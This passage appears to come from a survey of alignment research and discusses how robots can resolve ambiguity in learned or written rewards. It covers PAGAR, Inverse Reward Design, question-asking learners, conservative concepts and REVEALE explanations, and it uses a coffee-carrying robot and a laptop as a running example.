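Rob-ReL compares two given policies but doesn't produce a new one. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) trains a policy by minimax regret, using a method called Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR). The protagonist is the policy the robot will use. The antagonist is a second policy that learns to score as highly as possible under the current reward, so the gap between their scores estimates the protagonist's regret. A search then changes the reward to widen the gap, while a penalty keeps the reward consistent with the demonstrations. The protagonist trains to close the gap, and the cycle repeats.

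For example, if the protagonist takes the short way past the laptop, the search will find a reward that penalises that route. The antagonist learns to take the detour, which opens a gap of 3.36, and the protagonist has to change its route.

One objection is that if the set of rewards is broad enough, a robot that tries to account for all of them can find no policy worth carrying out. Large regret is unavoidable if the set contains both a reward and its negation. It can also be unavoidable with the feasible set itself when the robot moves to a new environment.

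Zhou and Li respond by keeping only the rewards under which the demonstrator did well. In the simplest version, a reward stays in the set if at most $k$ policies do at least as well as the demonstrator's. In the first room, we can treat each of the twelve routes as a policy. All twelve do at least as well as the demonstrated route under the zero reward, and also under a reward for crossing the rug, which ranks the demonstrated route among the worst. Setting $k$ to five excludes both rewards but keeps "off the rug and clear of the laptop", under which only three routes do at least as well.

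They prove that if $k$ is smaller than the number of policies the person would accept, some policy ranks high enough under every remaining reward. Any such policy is acceptable, provided that at least one remaining reward ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. The demonstrator's own policy always ranks high enough, so the robot always has an acceptable option. However, following that policy only imitates the demonstrator, and the proof doesn't cover a new room where the old route is impossible.

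Most tasks have too many policies to count, so in practice PAGAR limits how far the best policy under a reward may outscore the demonstrator. If the limit is too strict, the set shrinks to a single reward and the method becomes ordinary IRL. If it is too loose, the paralysis returns. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a strict limit and adjusting it based on the results, but this requires a way to judge them without knowing the true reward.

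In experiments from 2024, they added PAGAR to existing imitation methods such as GAIL. In small mazes where the agent could see only the area in front of it, the combined methods learned good policies from ten demonstrations with less practice than the originals. One variant also did so from a single demonstration. The researchers then tested transfer, which is more relevant here, by using ten demonstrations from one maze to train agents in mazes with more obstacles or a different layout. PAGAR again did better than the methods it was compared with. The gains were smaller for simulated walking robots that learned only from recorded data. The average score rose from 80.8 to 92.9 on one of four tasks, by a few points on two others, and not at all on the fourth.

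### When the designer writes the reward down

A written reward leaves much the same ambiguity as a demonstration. Suppose a designer imagines a room with no laptop and gives a robot a reward of 10 for reaching the desk and −1 for each step on the rug. The reward has no term for laptops, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero. A robot that optimizes this reward as written will carry coffee past a laptop as readily as past a chair.

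Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. If $w^*$ lists the intended weights and $\tilde w$ the written ones, the probability of writing $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\; w^* \!\cdot \tilde\phi\big)$$

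where $\tilde\phi$ lists the average feature totals that a robot following $\tilde w$ would collect in the imagined environment, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at this task. In a room without a laptop, the total for closeness to a laptop is zero whatever the designer writes. The intended weight on the laptop therefore has no effect on the probability, and the robot should remain as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

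The exact calculation has to consider every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by finding the behaviour that the written reward produces in the imagined environment, then running maximum-entropy IRL on that behaviour as if it were a set of demonstrations. A larger $\beta$ corresponds to more demonstrations.

A robot that maximises average reward ignores its uncertainty about the laptop. If the laptop's reward weight is equally likely to be −5 or 5, the average is zero, and the robot behaves as if it had taken the written reward literally. The researchers therefore sample possible weights and choose the trajectory that does best under the worst of them.

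This rule needs a reference point. Suppose a feature is 1 for a route past the laptop and 0 for one that avoids it, and its weight could be −5 or 5. Passing the laptop has a worst-case reward of −5 and avoiding it has a reward of 0, so the robot avoids it. If we subtract 1 from the feature, the two routes get 0 and −1. The difference between them is the same, but now avoiding the laptop has a worst-case reward of −5, so the robot walks past it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered several reference points. If the starting state counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average features from the imagined environment count as zero, it tries to reproduce what it would have encountered there. The second option worked best in their tests, although they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

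The main experiment in "Inverse Reward Design" (2017) used a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer's map had only dirt, grass and a target, while 5 per cent of the test map was lava. Robots that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava. Robots that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning mostly avoided it, even when they had no feature for lava and received only a list of 50 numbers for each square, because lava produced unfamiliar numbers. They did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

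The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including, in the paper's example, "a giant pot of gold". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions, an idea taken up in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then infers one reward that explains them all. A designer who had to write a reward for a room with a laptop would be less likely to forget the laptop.

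A related problem arises with language models, where a common procedure is to generate several answers and keep the one that a learned reward model scores highest. That may be an odd answer that the model has scored too highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes pessimism as a remedy. In its theoretical setting, the true reward depends only on familiar features of the text, and the learned reward is wrong only about unfamiliar ones. This setting resembles Lavaland, but it assumes that unfamiliar features don't matter to people, whereas in Lavaland they could be disastrous.

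### Asking about cases that separate the hypotheses

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argues that a safe learner must notice when its examples leave an important question open and ask its operators about it. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), call this task inductive ambiguity identification. They illustrate it with a story, possibly a fable, about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the pictures of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks from a cloudy one, so it had learned to measure brightness. A better learner would have noticed that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and asked about them.

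One approach is KWIK learning, which stands for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise it asks, and the reply eliminates some of them. After watching the mug-carrier make three trips that avoid the rug and stay clear of the laptop, a learner with our three hypotheses would ask whether it may pass near the laptop. If the person says no, only the narrowest hypothesis is left. If they say yes, the learner must also ask about the rug.

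The number of questions the learner asks depends on how many hypotheses it starts with. If it considers all 4,096 ways of sorting the twelve routes, the remaining hypotheses differ on each of the nine routes it hasn't seen, so it has to ask about all nine. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016 that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses. The guarantee also requires one of the hypotheses to be right. Otherwise, all the remaining ones may give the same wrong answer, in which case the learner will not ask.

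A learner may also ask many questions without finding the one that matters. Arbital, a website about AI alignment, describes a tank classifier that shows its user random images of medium brightness and asks whether each is a tank. The replies locate the boundary between bright and dim more exactly, but brightness is the wrong concept. The learner needs to notice that a quite different concept, such as the presence of a tank, also separates the examples. Soares worries that a system might spend its first week asking irrelevant questions about wind and its second asking about elevation, and only reach the important question after its operators have lost interest.

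Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied on Arbital that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what people would say about an unclear case. In his view, the difficulty is giving the system the goal of asking when people want it to. Language models now make his claim about prediction more plausible, and some robots use them to choose which questions to ask.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person teaching a robot arm to carry a coffee cup. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so its distance from a laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. The researchers model this by giving each feature its own $\beta$:

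$$P(\xi) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

When $\beta_i$ is close to zero, changing the weight $w_i$ barely affects the probability of any trajectory, so the demonstrations provide almost no information about that weight.

The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which an agent did or did not pursue that feature. To avoid irrelevant questions, a language model removes features that people are unlikely to care about, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from them, it gives more weight to what they show about the laptop and less to everything else.

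Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it only showed the person what it had learned so far. The differences were statistically significant but small. The researchers had the robot always name the right feature and told participants in advance that all four features mattered. The study therefore tested whether naming a feature helps people teach, not whether the robot can find the right feature or recognise when a person really doesn't care about one.

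The method also depends on features varying, so it would not help with the original mug-carrier. If someone passes well clear of the laptop on every trip, purely out of habit, the distance hardly varies, and the robot will conclude that they care about the distance.

### Staying close to the examples

A robot that can't ask may restrict itself to options that every plausible hypothesis accepts. Taylor and colleagues discuss this as "conservative concepts". Their example is a machine that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and has to make a new screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept a very tiny screwdriver, which is cheaper to make and useless. The narrowest rule accepts only exact copies of the 10,000 screwdrivers, which the machine can't produce. A conservative concept lies between these extremes and leads the machine to make a fairly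 ordinary screwdriver.

Optimisation creates the need for such a concept. Soares cites Russell's observation that a system which maximises a function of some variables will often push the others to extreme values. A random route that satisfies "reach the desk" might stay well away from the laptop, but a robot looking for the shortest route will pass within a centimetre of it if that saves a step.

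After the three trips, a robot that takes only routes acceptable under every remaining hypothesis would use only the three that avoid both the rug and the laptop. If those were blocked, it would stand at the door with the mug, even though the person might have been happy to let it carry the mug past the laptop.

Arbital also suggests using conservatism to detect ambiguity. The learner generates random examples of the concept it has learned and checks whether it can tell them from the real ones. If the mug-carrier's robot has learned "anything goes", half of its random routes will cross the rug, while none of the demonstrated routes do, so the robot can identify the rug as something to ask about.

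How far a concept should extend beyond the examples is still a matter of judgement. Taylor and colleagues were not sure that "conservative" describes a single natural property. A route one centimetre to the left of a demonstrated one is surely acceptable, and a route across the rug may not be, but we can tell the difference only because we know that rugs get dirty.

### Letting the person check the learned reward

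Questions about behaviour reveal the learner's hypothesis only indirectly. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, have the learner explain its reward function so that the person can accept or reject it. In their example, a self-driving car learns from recordings that show a driver stopping for a pedestrian walking two dogs, but never show a dog alone. The driver's reward might concern only pedestrians, pedestrians with dogs, pedestrians or dogs, or any object, including leaves and plastic bags. All four fit the recordings, but a car that learns to stop only for pedestrians with dogs may not stop for a stray dog.

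In the REVEALE method, the person picks a situation, and the learner reports the reward it assigns there and how much each feature contributes. A low contribution from "dog" reveals the mistake, even if the situation also includes a pedestrian. If the person rejects the explanation, the learner shows two explanations from different rewards that fit the demonstrations, and the person picks the better one. The learner then updates its beliefs and tries again. For the mug-carrying robot, an explanation that gives the laptop a weight of zero would reveal the problem before the robot went near a laptop.

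If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each choice between two random explanations eliminates half of the remaining rewards on average, so seven choices eliminate about 99 per cent. A person who could state exactly how much each feature contributes would need to do so only once.

In 2023, Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five simulated tasks, including a version of Lavaland whose demonstrations contained no lava. It predicted preferences between new trajectories more accurately than methods that learned from ranked demonstrations alone. Those methods stopped improving after 128 demonstrations for simple rewards and 1,024 for neural networks, because further demonstrations added nothing new about the test situations. The experiments appear to have used simulated feedback, so they don't show how reliably people would spot a wrong explanation.

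The form of the explanation also mattered. One type showed how strongly each feature affected the reward but not whether the effect was positive or negative, so the learner found out that lava was important but not whether to seek it or avoid it. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) proposed an experiment to find out which kinds of explanation people understand best as tasks become more complicated.

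A person can also test a finished system without asking it to explain itself. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) constructs short sets of questions about what a robot would do or prefer, chosen so that a rational robot can pass only if its reward agrees with the person's. These tests can detect a bad reward but don't repair it. Their main assumption is that the person and the robot describe the world with the same features, and REVEALE has a similar limit.
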